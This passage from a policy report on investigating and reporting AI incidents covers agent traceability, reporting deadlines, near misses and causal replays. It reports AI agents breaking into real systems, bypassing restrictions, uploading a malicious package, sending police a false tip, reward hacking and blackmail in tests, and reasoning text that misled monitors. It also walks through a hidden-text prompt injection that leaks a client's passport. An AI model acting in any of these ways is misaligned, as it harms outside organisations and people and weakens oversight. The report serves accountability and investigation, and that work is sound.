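3. The AI company knows which reseller's agent was running.
4. The reseller knows which customer account gave the instruction.
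5. An identity-checking firm knows who opened the account.

If each organisation has a 90 percent chance of still having its record, and the losses are independent, the chance that all five survive is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59

Even with fairly reliable record-keeping, the police fail to reach the customer in about 41 percent of cases. To succeed 90 percent of the time, they would need each organisation to have about a 98 percent chance of keeping its record.

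Keeping copies is a cheaper solution. If two organisations hold each link, and each has a 90 percent chance of keeping it, the link survives 99 percent of the time and the whole chain survives 95 percent of the time. Each organisation could, for example, also store the reference number its neighbour uses. The copies have to be independent, though. If everyone deletes records after 30 days and Marie complains on day 40, the second copy is gone too.

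An incomplete chain of records can still be useful. If only the reseller's record of its customer is missing, the police can still identify the reseller, and Marie can claim compensation from it if the law makes whoever deployed the agent pay first. The customer's identity matters more for punishing the swindler and for dividing the loss among several parties.

### Stolen accounts and forged marks

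A complete chain may still end at an innocent person whose account was stolen. Hilbert describes an AI agent that used stolen credentials to enter another company's systems while escaping from a security test. Tracing the intrusion through those credentials alone would have cast suspicion on their rightful owner.

Chan and colleagues warn that innocent users may lack the money or expertise to show flaws in an identification system, and say that identifiers should not be the only evidence. The account holder's name would appear in the records whether he or a thief sent the email, so the police need other evidence, such as the device and location used to log in, whether the password had recently changed, and where the money went.

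Someone can create a misleading AI mark simply by using the real system. Suppose a photograph shows a police officer beating a prisoner. Someone who wants to discredit it could run the file through an AI system and circulate the marked copy. The signed note would be accurate, because the system did process the picture, but many people would conclude that the beating never happened. The photographer's best defence is the original file, preferably with a signed note from the camera.

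Someone could write a false news report, have Claude translate it, and then blame Anthropic's model for inventing the story. The translation would carry a real watermark even though the model didn't invent the story. A thief who obtained a company's watermark key could produce marked text that the company's model had never processed. One reason to control access to detectors is that an attacker who can test thousands of variations may learn what triggers the detector and use that to forge a watermark.

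### Anonymity and court orders

The best argument against linking every agent to a named person is that some people have good reasons to stay anonymous. A nurse might use an agent to send a newspaper evidence that her hospital neglects patients. If the agent carries her name, or an identifier that her employer can easily trace, she may keep quiet. Chan and colleagues also fear that advertisers and governments could learn a lot about a user by following an agent's identifier across services, as companies use cookies to follow people across websites.

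Complete anonymity has drawbacks too. One man used AI to generate music, created many fake accounts to stream it, and defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars. Services can't easily stop this if one person can pose as thousands of listeners.

Chan and colleagues describe a compromise in which a trusted intermediary knows who is behind an agent and reveals the name only when necessary, much as internet providers can identify a customer in a criminal investigation. Others might see only that a real person is responsible. The intermediary could give the agent a different identifier for each service, so that the services couldn't combine their records to follow the user. But the services also couldn't tell when the same agent was misbehaving on several of them, so they would have to report incidents to the intermediary, which could link the incidents to that agent.

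An intermediary with a list of names is an obvious target for hackers and for governments that want to find their critics. Splitting each record between two bodies reduces the danger. Suppose Marie's swindler has customer number 4127. The software picks a random number, 6580, and gives it to one body. It gives the other body 7547, because the two numbers add up to 14127, whose last four digits are the customer number. Each number is useless alone, so a hacker would have to break into both bodies' systems. If the bodies are in different countries, a government would also need the cooperation of a foreign court.

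This protection depends on what the courts demand. A judge should require evidence of a specific harm and the identifier of the agent involved, and should order the release of one name at a time. The police could meet that standard in Marie's case, but a hospital that wanted to know which of its nurses had talked to a newspaper could not.

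## Reporting AI incidents in time to save the evidence

Investigators can trace an email to its sender only while the records linking them exist, and companies rarely set records aside until somebody reports an incident. Until then, evidence keeps disappearing. Software deletes logs when their retention period ends. The developer replaces the model, so nobody can rerun the task on the version that failed. Website owners rewrite the pages the agent read or repair the servers it broke into. If a record of the agent's actions survives, investigators may still be unable to test why it took them.

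### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website run by Services Australia, the agency that administers the country's public health insurance. The Australian government heard about it in September.

*OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of the company's later statement. OpenAI had been training and testing an experimental model, meant only for internal use, without the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to find out how much the government spent per person on skin-condition medicines in communities in Victoria. When the model had trouble finding the answer, it got the Medicare statistics portal's server to run its commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

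The dates below are in Australian time. Most come from documents a minister gave to parliament, as summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) dates the breach to June 18, which was still the date in California. The date of the agency's first questions to OpenAI comes from the Guardian, via Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

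| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an address where the public can send Services Australia security tips | 83 |
| September 11 | Agency staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| September 15 | Staff confirm the flaw, and the agency tells the government's cyber security centre | 88 |
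| September 19 | By this date, the prime minister's office has heard | 92 |
| September 22 | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 95 |
| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |

For the first 54 days of the delay before the email, OpenAI did not know about the incident. It started reviewing its old runs only after a separate incident in July, in which its agents got into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would not have shortened those 54 days, but it could have shortened the 29 that followed. A 15-day deadline would have required OpenAI to report by August 27, two weeks earlier than it did.

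Two weeks can matter a great deal. Suppose the portal kept its access logs for 90 days. The logs from the break-in would have expired on September 17, two days after the agency confirmed the flaw and five days before it asked OpenAI anything. A report on August 27 would have left three weeks to save them.

According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said it had wanted to complete its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account. It accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It is understandable to want to get things right, since a false alarm wastes other people's time and a mistaken report can frighten patients. But waiting didn't make the email accurate. In it, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, meaning passwords or digital keys. Eighteen days later, the company's public statement listed credentials among the things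 the model had retrieved. A short report in August, marked as preliminary, would probably have been no less reliable.

Albanese objected to both the delay and the choice of a public mailbox. His deputy, Richard Marles, called the delay "utterly unacceptable" but described the impact as relatively minor, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). The government caused some of the later delay. Its staff took almost 36 hours to notice the email, and the news took another eight days to reach the prime minister's office. A country that wants AI companies to report quickly has to give them a contact point that is staffed at night.

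The agency also had to repair the portal, which can destroy evidence by overwriting files an intruder left behind. By September 14 its staff were already strengthening the server's defences while they checked whether the reported flaw was real. Leaving the flaw open for an investigation would have been irresponsible, but anyone in this position should copy the server's disk and logs before making repairs.

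### Who has to report, and how fast

Three laws already set deadlines for reporting AI incidents, or soon will. Sidhu and colleagues compare their definitions.

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones | Large developers of frontier models |
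| What triggers the duty | A "serious incident" | A "critical safety incident" | The same as in California |
| To whom | A national market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office if the same company made the system and the model underneath | California's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority if danger is imminent | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
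| How fast | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Applies from | August 2, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Near misses | No | Only some cases of deception by a model | Only some cases of deception by a model |

Under the AI Act, an incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

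California lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them without permission, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm. The law reserves this term for risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
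3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

New York's legislature first tied its own definition to disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion of damage. It later adopted California's list.

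On the published facts, none of these laws would have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach, even if they had all applied in Australia in June. Nobody died or was hurt, and the portal kept working. The agent evaded Services Australia's restrictions, but OpenAI has not said that the agent deceived OpenAI, so the fourth item on California's list doesn't fit either.

In the EU, the duty to report incidents also starts before the duty to keep logs. Pustozerova and colleagues note that Article 73 has applied since August 2026, whereas the postponed requirements for high-risk systems, including logging, start in December 2027 at the earliest. A company may therefore have to report the cause of a death more than a year before it has to record anything that would reveal it. The rules defining high-risk systems are in the same chapter as the postponed requirements, so a company might even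 argue that it has no high-risk system to report on yet. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The EU's voluntary code for these developers acknowledges that nobody can reconstruct all the relevant information afterwards.

Australia may go further. On November 10 the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare breach. One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). This wording has no minimum level of harm, so a duty based on it would cover another break-in like the one in June. So far the government has only agreed to consider such a duty, and the recommendations contain no reporting rule or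 start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

If a reporting deadline runs from when a company becomes aware of an incident, a company that never looks through its old runs never has to report the incidents in them. When OpenAI reviewed its old runs, the result was a scandal. Lawmakers could reduce the incentive to stay ignorant by requiring regular reviews and by counting the deadline from when a competent review would have found the incident.

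### Near misses

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely fly at that point in the approach. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

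A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. It often has the same causes as a disaster but leaves better evidence, because the witnesses are alive and the equipment is intact. Near misses are also more common, so investigators can compare several.

Official definitions mostly exclude near misses. The OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries, counts an event as an AI incident only if it leads to harm, and calls an event that could plausibly do so a "hazard". The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also accepts "near harm". If an AI agent that helps to run an electricity grid ordered a shutdown that would black out a city, and an engineer cancelled the order a minute before it took effect, Article 73 would not require a report, because nothing was disrupted. California would require one only if the agent had also deceived the company that developed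 it and so materially increased a catastrophic risk. If the agent had openly announced the shutdown, or had deceived only the grid company, nobody would have to report it.

A better trigger for reporting on agents would be an action, such as entering a system without permission or getting around a restriction, whether or not harm follows. This could produce too many reports. OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". If one run in a million involved an agent getting past an access restriction, two billion runs would produce 2,000 reports, and officials would soon stop reading them. A company could instead report the first case of each kind in full and then send a monthly count of the rest, with an immediate report if a later case was more serious or had a different cause. This would also settle whether the same failure on several occasions counts as one incident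 or many, which Sidhu and colleagues leave open. The June runs affected Services Australia and three other Australian bodies, but they didn't all involve the same failure. One was an exposed access key, so a single report about "Australian websites" would have hidden differences that matter to anyone looking for causes.

### Aviation's confidential system

The TWA crash led the United States to set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew voluntarily send it accounts of mistakes and near misses. NASA has received more than two million reports, and it removes the names before sharing any of them.

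The system's designers gave people a reason to report their own mistakes. A pilot who reports a violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence, though the violation can still go on the pilot's record. This protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, or pilots found to have committed another violation in the previous five years. NASA was a sensible choice to receive the reports because it has no power to punish pilots.

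A similar system for AI would collect reports that mandatory reporting misses. An engineer may see an agent bypass a restriction and know that no law requires a report, or that her manager would rather not send one. In aviation, the person who made the mistake usually fears the regulator, but this engineer has more reason to fear her employer. Lower fines would do little to protect her, so the system would need to offer her confidentiality and protection from dismissal.

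Once NASA has removed the name from a confidential report, nobody can go back to the reporter for more detail, which makes it harder to find the cause of a particular incident. An AI reporting system could address this by having the body that receives the report secure the trace before removing the names. The number of reports is also a poor measure of how often something happens, because people report most when they fear punishment or when a problem is already in the news.

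Mandatory reporting works better for serious harm, where the authorities need to know which company was involved and must be able to demand its records. Voluntary reporting brings in more near misses and embarrassing mistakes. Governments should have both, and be careful about adding criminal penalties. The Australian review also recommended exploring a "failure to prevent" offence, but if a company could be prosecuted for every break-in by its agents, its lawyers would want to say as little as possible. Reduced penalties for companies that report within days and preserve the evidence would weaken that incentive to stay quiet. Like the ASRS protection, the reductions shouldn't cover deliberate acts.

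### What to put in a report

A company can't explain an incident within a day, but it can say that one has happened. The first report should therefore be short, with a fuller one to follow. Besides the model version, tools, settings and redacted log discussed earlier, it should include:

- when the incident happened, when the company discovered it and when it reported it
- which other organisations may hold relevant records, and when those records will expire
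- what the company has changed since, such as a new system prompt or a blocked tool
- the name of someone who can answer questions at any hour
- each suspected cause, with a label for how certain it is

As soon as the report arrives, the authority should order everyone named in it to preserve their evidence. For the Medicare breach, the order would have gone to OpenAI, Services Australia and any company whose tools the agent had used. The order should cover the model's weights and the software around the model as well as the logs, because investigators may want to rerun the task. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes. At the price of 2 cents per gigabyte a month assumed earlier, saving its weights would cost only $40 a month.

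An order to preserve logs could expire after 90 days unless an investigator renewed it, so that false alarms didn't lead to private data being kept permanently. The company could keep the material sealed in the meantime. The order would also help a court later, because a company that deleted its logs after receiving one could hardly claim the deletion was routine.

The AI Act has a weaker safeguard, which requires a provider investigating a serious incident to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This protects the system from a hasty repair, but it does not stop another company's logs from expiring.

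A good model for the last item on the list is the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF), one of several schemes for classifying entries in the AI Incident Database. Each technical cause gets the label "known" or "potential". Someone filling in a report on the Medicare breach today might write:

| Suspected cause | Label | Basis, or what would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The portal had a flaw that let outsiders run commands | Known | Services Australia's testers confirmed the flaw |
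| The agent had access to the live internet without all the usual safeguards | Known | OpenAI's statement |
| Training had rewarded the model for finding answers, whatever methods it used | Potential | Training records, and reruns of the task on earlier versions of the model |

Without the labels, a reader might think the third cause is as well established as the first. The column on what would settle it also shows the authority which records to preserve, in this case the earlier versions of the model.

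"Potential" could mean a 5 percent or a 90 percent chance, so a company that can defend a range should give one. A third label, "excluded", would be useful if the company had to describe the test that ruled the cause out, because investigators can wrongly exclude a cause, as the Navy's did after the USS Iowa explosion. Later versions of the report should keep the old labels visible. If OpenAI's first notice had marked the absence of stolen credentials as "potential", the correction would have looked like ordinary progress in an investigation.

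### Incidents that nobody reports

No one knows how many AI incidents go unreported. As mentioned earlier, people rather than monitors reported 38.3 percent of incidents in generative AI cloud services, which is a good reason to give users an easy way to complain. But this figure does not measure under-reporting, because it includes only incidents that a person or a monitor noticed.

The Medicare breach is more direct evidence. OpenAI's monitoring missed it for almost two months, and Services Australia, whose server it was, apparently didn't notice either. Anthropic's October 2026 review of its own models also turned up incidents long after they had happened. OpenAI and Anthropic have large security teams, so a small firm that adapts someone else's model is likely to miss more. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the signs of an incident are often scattered among several companies, none of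 which can see them all, and AI has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses.

Researchers can estimate the number of missing incidents by comparing two lists, as biologists do when they count fish. Suppose one database holds 60 incidents from a certain month, another holds 50, and 10 appear in both. The second database found 10 of the first one's 60, or a sixth. If it finds a sixth of all incidents, its own 50 imply a total of 300:

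estimated total = incidents on list 1 × incidents on list 2 / incidents on both = 60 × 50 / 10 = 300

The two databases together hold 100 different incidents, so 200 would be missing. The method assumes the lists are independent. If both databases take their cases from the same newspapers, a famous incident is likely to appear in both and an obscure one in neither. The overlap is then too large, which makes the estimate too low. A regulator's confidential reports would make a much better second list than another collection of press stories.

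### What the incident databases can show

The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public and ranks its most frequent contributors. The OECD's monitor collects cases from reputable news media. These collections are good for finding precedents. A hospital considering buying a diagnostic system can look up how similar ones have failed, and a regulator can see that the same kind of fraud has appeared in several countries.

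Incident databases compiled from news reports are a poor guide to how often AI fails. If the number of entries doubles in a year, AI may have become more dangerous, more people may be using it, or journalists may have become more interested. To calculate a rate, a researcher would also need to know how often people used the systems without trouble, and newspapers don't report that.

Incident databases show even less about causes. The AI Incident Database covers "alleged" harm in which an AI system is "implicated", so an entry does not establish that the system caused anything. Ezell and colleagues point out that such databases usually lack sensitive records such as an agent's reasoning text or browser history. Two chatbot failures from the spring of 2025 illustrate the difficulty of finding causes. In April, an OpenAI model began to flatter its users excessively. In May, xAI's chatbot Grok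 began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. From the outside, both chatbots had suddenly begun to say strange things. xAI traced Grok's behaviour to a change in its system prompt. OpenAI, with full access to its own records, could say only that several training changes that had each looked beneficial might together have caused the flattery.

A journalist could not have told these causes apart by reading the conversations, and a database compiled from news stories could record only what each company chose to disclose. Such a database could not have included the Medicare breach until September 24, when Albanese announced it, 97 days after the agent broke in.

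## Finding the cause of an AI incident from the records

Even someone with full access to a company's records has to work out which recorded events caused the harm. The company that built the system usually understands it best, but it may have to pay if its design is at fault. It is therefore worth deciding in advance who will investigate.

### Who should investigate

Aviation has separate inquiries for safety and for fault. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, sets the international rules for investigating air accidents. Under these rules, investigations aim only to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. Countries must also keep witness statements and cockpit recordings from being used for other purposes, unless an authority decides that the need to disclose them outweighs the damage to future investigations.

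American law also bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report in a lawsuit for damages. The NTSB applies this to the Board's own reports, which give its conclusions on probable cause. Courts may still use its investigators' factual reports, and the investigators may testify about what they found but may not give opinions.

Protecting what people tell investigators is meant to get them to talk. An engineer who switched off a monitor to meet a deadline has good reason to keep quiet if her words could be used in a lawsuit against her employer. Protection makes honesty less risky but doesn't guarantee it, as the silence about the Alaska Airlines door plug showed.

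Even if investigators won't help a victim prove who was at fault, courts can still hold someone responsible, but the victim may have to pay experts to repeat much of the investigators' work. Fear of a lawsuit can keep an engineer from talking, but it can't change logs that already exist, so AI investigations could avoid some of this duplication by sharing them with courts. A sensible law would protect what employees tell investigators and the investigators' opinions on the cause, but let courts use the traces and the raw results of any tests.

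Outsiders can also investigate by agreement. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that METR, which evaluates AI models, would independently investigate four incidents in which versions of Claude had broken into real computer systems. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information with it. The agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended if both sides consent. The access is generous, but Anthropic chose the investigator and could have refused to have one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that, after later disclosures by the company, Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce called for "independent, credible, third-party verification". Stosz used to run the American government's centre for AI standards.

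A public investigation body would need powers that don't depend on a company's consent. In 2025 Ezell and colleagues proposed giving investigators the system's documentation and access to the system, as well as the logs and tool records described earlier. The body should be able to demand all of this from every company involved, run the exact version of the model that failed, and publish its findings even if the developer objects. It should have no power to impose fines. It would also need its own right of access to evidence, which safety investigators lacked after the explosion in West, Texas.

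### From a timeline to a list of causes

Suppose a travel agency's AI agent is comparing hotels for a client, and it emails her passport scan to a stranger. The investigator starts with a timeline:

- 10:02: The client asks the agent to find a hotel in Lisbon.
- 10:04: The agent opens a hotel's web page, which contains hidden text telling AI agents to send the guest's passport to a certain address.
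- 10:05: The agent opens the folder that holds the client's documents.
- 10:06: The agent sends the email.

The trace provides most of this, but it won't show why the agent could open that folder. Sidhu and colleagues would also preserve organisational records, such as approvals, documented safeguards and changes made after launch. These might show that an employee gave the agent access in March for a single booking and forgot to remove it.

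The next step is to list possible causes under the three headings that Ezell and colleagues use. System factors include the agent's training, its standing instructions and the software around the model. Contextual factors include the wording of the request, the tools and the information the agent found. Cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding a request, arise from the other two, so an investigator who finds one still needs to look for the system and contextual factors behind it.

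| Heading | Possible cause | What to change in a rerun |
|---|---|---|
| System | The software passes text from web pages to the model without screening it | Turn screening on |
| Contextual | The web page contained malicious instructions | Remove the hidden text |
| Contextual | The agent could open the client's documents | Remove its access |
| Cognitive | The model treated the page's text as a request from the client | Label the text as coming from a stranger |

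The headings can overlap. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a reward function, the formula that scores an agent's behaviour in training. It is part of the system, but it also defines the agent's task. The overlap matters little as long as the cause appears somewhere on the list and someone can act on it.

Some disagreements will remain even when the timeline is complete. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that there may be "no single truth of what happened" when people and agents work together. If the client wrote "give the hotel whatever it needs", she may have meant her travel dates, while the agency may think she agreed to send her passport. Rerunning the task can't show what she meant.

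### Rerunning the task with one factor removed

The investigator now runs the task 200 times with the original page and 200 times with the hidden text removed. The agent leaks the passport in 60 of the first set and 3 of the second, or 30 percent and 1.5 percent. The formula for the probability of causation, used earlier for diseases, gives

(30 − 1.5) / 30 = 95 percent

In other words, about 3 of the 60 leaks would have happened without the hidden text. The estimate depends on several assumptions:

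- The reruns reproduce the original conditions, including the model version, the settings and the results from each tool.
- The two versions of the page differ only in the hidden text.
- The hidden text never prevents a leak that would otherwise have happened.
- Whoever counts the leaks applies the same definition to both sets.

Even if all of these hold, chance variation in 400 runs leaves a range of roughly 84 to 98 percent. The investigator also needs many runs because the agent behaves properly in 70 percent of them even with the malicious page. Someone who reran the task only five times would have a 17 percent chance of seeing no leak, and might wrongly rule out the page as the cause.

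Suppose the investigator then restores the hidden text but removes the agent's access to the client's documents, and finds no leaks in 200 runs. The access was also a but-for cause. The two probabilities add to far more than 100 percent because the leak needed both the hidden text and the access, so nobody should use them as shares of the blame. They are more useful for choosing a remedy. The developer could screen web pages, and the travel agency could restrict access to passports, even if nobody catches the person who wrote the hidden text.

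A rerun shows how often the page would cause a leak, but only the trace can show that the agent opened this page on the day of the incident. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish reproducing an incident from collecting evidence that a court will accept. A company that has prepared only to reproduce incidents may be unable to prove that its log is genuine.

### A replay test on a real incident

The four incidents that METR is investigating all happened during cybersecurity exercises in which Claude had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional network. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left access open. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. Claude downloaded the company's user records and deleted an account.

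Anthropic's researchers went back to points in the transcript, edited what the model had seen, and let it continue. They counted how often it acted against the real company:

| What the researchers added | Any action against the company | Attempts to change data, bypass a login or scan the system |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| A registration record showing an established business | 67% | 17% |
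| A banner on the company's system forbidding access | 23% | 2% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

The model had already written that the company was real, so further proof made little difference, but an explicit ban had a large effect. If the missing banner is the suspected cause, the formula gives a 67 percent probability that it was responsible when any action counts as harm, and about 90 percent when only the more aggressive actions count. The investigator therefore has to define the harm before counting. Otherwise, they could choose the definition that gives the answer they want.

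The company had done nothing wrong by not displaying a banner. A factor can make a large difference in a replay without being anyone's fault, so investigators still have to judge duties and precautions, as they would for any other accident.

### When complete logs are not enough

A log records one run, which may be unusual. In another of the four incidents, an unreleased Anthropic model broke into several outside systems, recognised the name of a real company, and stopped. When the researchers restarted it from the same point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of the reruns, so someone who read only the original transcript could wrongly conclude that the model reliably stops after identifying a target as real.

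Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes similar variation in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model could not have reached anyone without it, but that doesn't explain why only nine runs exceeded the scope.

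The result of a replay also depends on where the investigator makes the change. In the most serious of the four incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library from which programmers install software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The researchers reran parts of this incident with an added reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. The model stopped in 90 percent of reruns when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in only 40 percent when it came three steps earlier. An investigator who tested only one position could conclude that the missing reminder was decisive or that it was fairly unimportant, depending on the position.

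Investigators usually can't repeat a task on the live internet, where pages change and the agent might do more harm. If nobody saved the original pages, someone has to imitate them. For its longer replays, Anthropic had another Claude model write the responses that websites and tools would have given. This is a problem if the dispute is about whether the model thought its surroundings were real, because in the replay they are simulated. In one simulated exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so its 31 percent is a poor guide to what it would do on the real internet.

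### Why stated reasoning can mislead

In July 2026 Anthropic attributed the first three incidents mostly to operational failures. The models had regularly written that the internet was simulated, so the company concluded that they had attacked real targets believing these were part of the exercise. It withdrew this explanation in September, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

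The later tests gave good reason for the change. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results that the model had received during the PyPI incident, one at a time. The copies classified 79 percent of the results as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning text clearly identified the systems as real at only about 1 percent of its steps.

The researchers also tested whether the stated belief caused the action. Just before the model committed to uploading the package, they added strong hints that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at around 45 percent. If the belief had caused the action, the second share should have fallen. A blunt statement that the host was on the public internet did stop the model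 from uploading the package by the original route.

A model questioned after an incident may answer differently if told that the operators will not read its answers. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real harm in 13 percent of its answers, and in 27 percent when told this. Anthropic also used tools that try to translate a model's internal activity into words. Their output sometimes described the internet as real when the model's reasoning text called it fake, but such tools can invent explanations, and Anthropic treated this evidence as weak.

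Reasoning text can also mislead whoever reads it. In the PyPI incident, an automated monitor flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the model's reasoning, and about 50 percent when the reasoning was removed. Human investigators could be misled in the same way, so they should read the tool calls before the reasoning.

### Anthropic's October 2026 review

Investigators have to find an incident before they can explain it, and Anthropic's first search missed one of four break-ins. That search covered about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests but left out a set that also involved internet access. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material for METR, and found the fourth break-in, which dated from January. The company then ran a broader scan of about 481 million transcripts, which picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no other case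 as severe.

Milder cases emerged the next month. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds: using a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, bypassing a restriction to reach data that required a fee or access token, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a web-page fetching tool. Some cases involved American government websites. Anthropic judged that they had "minimal real-world impact".

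The best-documented case began on July 18, 2026. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page seeking information about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, the model sent the police a false tip, claiming to remember someone "matching the description" near the scene. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic found it in its own test logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It notified the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), though the company's report gives October 8. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and at least nine more to notify the police.

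According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic attributed most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. Persistence didn't explain the false tip, because nothing had blocked the model. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. Anthropic thought the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. The wording of the tip fits this explanation a little better than deliberate deception, because the web page contained no description of a suspect for anyone to match.

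Replays could test both parts of that explanation. One set would add a ban on submitting forms. Another would replace the police page with a harmless one, such as a restaurant's comment form. If the model invented experiences on that page just as often, the murder case probably had no special role.

"Persistence" is less satisfactory as a cause because it describes what the cases have in common but not where the tendency came from. Anthropic said its view might change with further analysis. It also said its new tools blocked all the cases it had described, but it already knew about those cases when it tested the tools, so this is weak evidence that they will block the next one. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing flaws in their systems. An official investigator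 could examine the details without publishing them.

### Tracing behaviour back to training

To find out whether something in training caused a behaviour, an investigator would ideally retrain the model without that part of the training. Retraining a large model costs far more than rerunning a task a few hundred times, so most explanations that trace a behaviour to training rest on indirect evidence.

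An AI incident can be hard to trace to a specific change. After an update on April 25, 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o model began flattering its users. OpenAI soon withdrew the update, which stopped the flattery and showed that the update had caused it, but not which part of the update was responsible. Ezell and colleagues report that OpenAI suspected changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, which may have caused the problem only in combination.

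Suppose a developer makes three changes to a model, and any two of them together make it flatter people. Testing each change alone reveals no problem. After the release, removing any one change doesn't help either, because the other two remain. Both tests make each change look harmless, although together the changes caused the problem. To find the cause, the developer has to test combinations of changes. Three changes give eight versions of the model, and ten changes give 1,024.

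Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning that Mythos 5 showed in the PyPI incident. A classifier found mild forms of it in 3.4 percent of the model's training episodes early in reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards successful behaviour, and in 2 percent late in that stage. This decline suggests that training did not generally reward such reasoning. But in about 0.025 percent of episodes, the model called reckless or dishonest behaviour acceptable because its surroundings were simulated. Many of these episodes came from faulty tasks whose intended solution was unavailable, much like the exercise that went wrong. The low overall rate doesn't rule out a large effect from a small group of episodes.

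Researchers can also test a suspected cause by adding it and checking whether the same behavior appears. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to reward hack, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. It then tested this version in a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The altered model carried out the attack in 38 percent of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. This is good evidence that this kind of training can produce such attacks, but it doesn't show that it caused the real one, which involved another company's models and training.

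Claims about the influence of particular texts are harder to check. In tests, Claude sometimes resorted to blackmail. Anthropic believes this behaviour originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The company also says it has removed the behaviour from newer models, but a remedy can work without revealing the cause, much as aspirin relieves headaches of many kinds. A stronger test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with such text and one without, and compare how often each resorts to blackmail. Using smaller models would make this affordable, though the result might not hold for larger ones.

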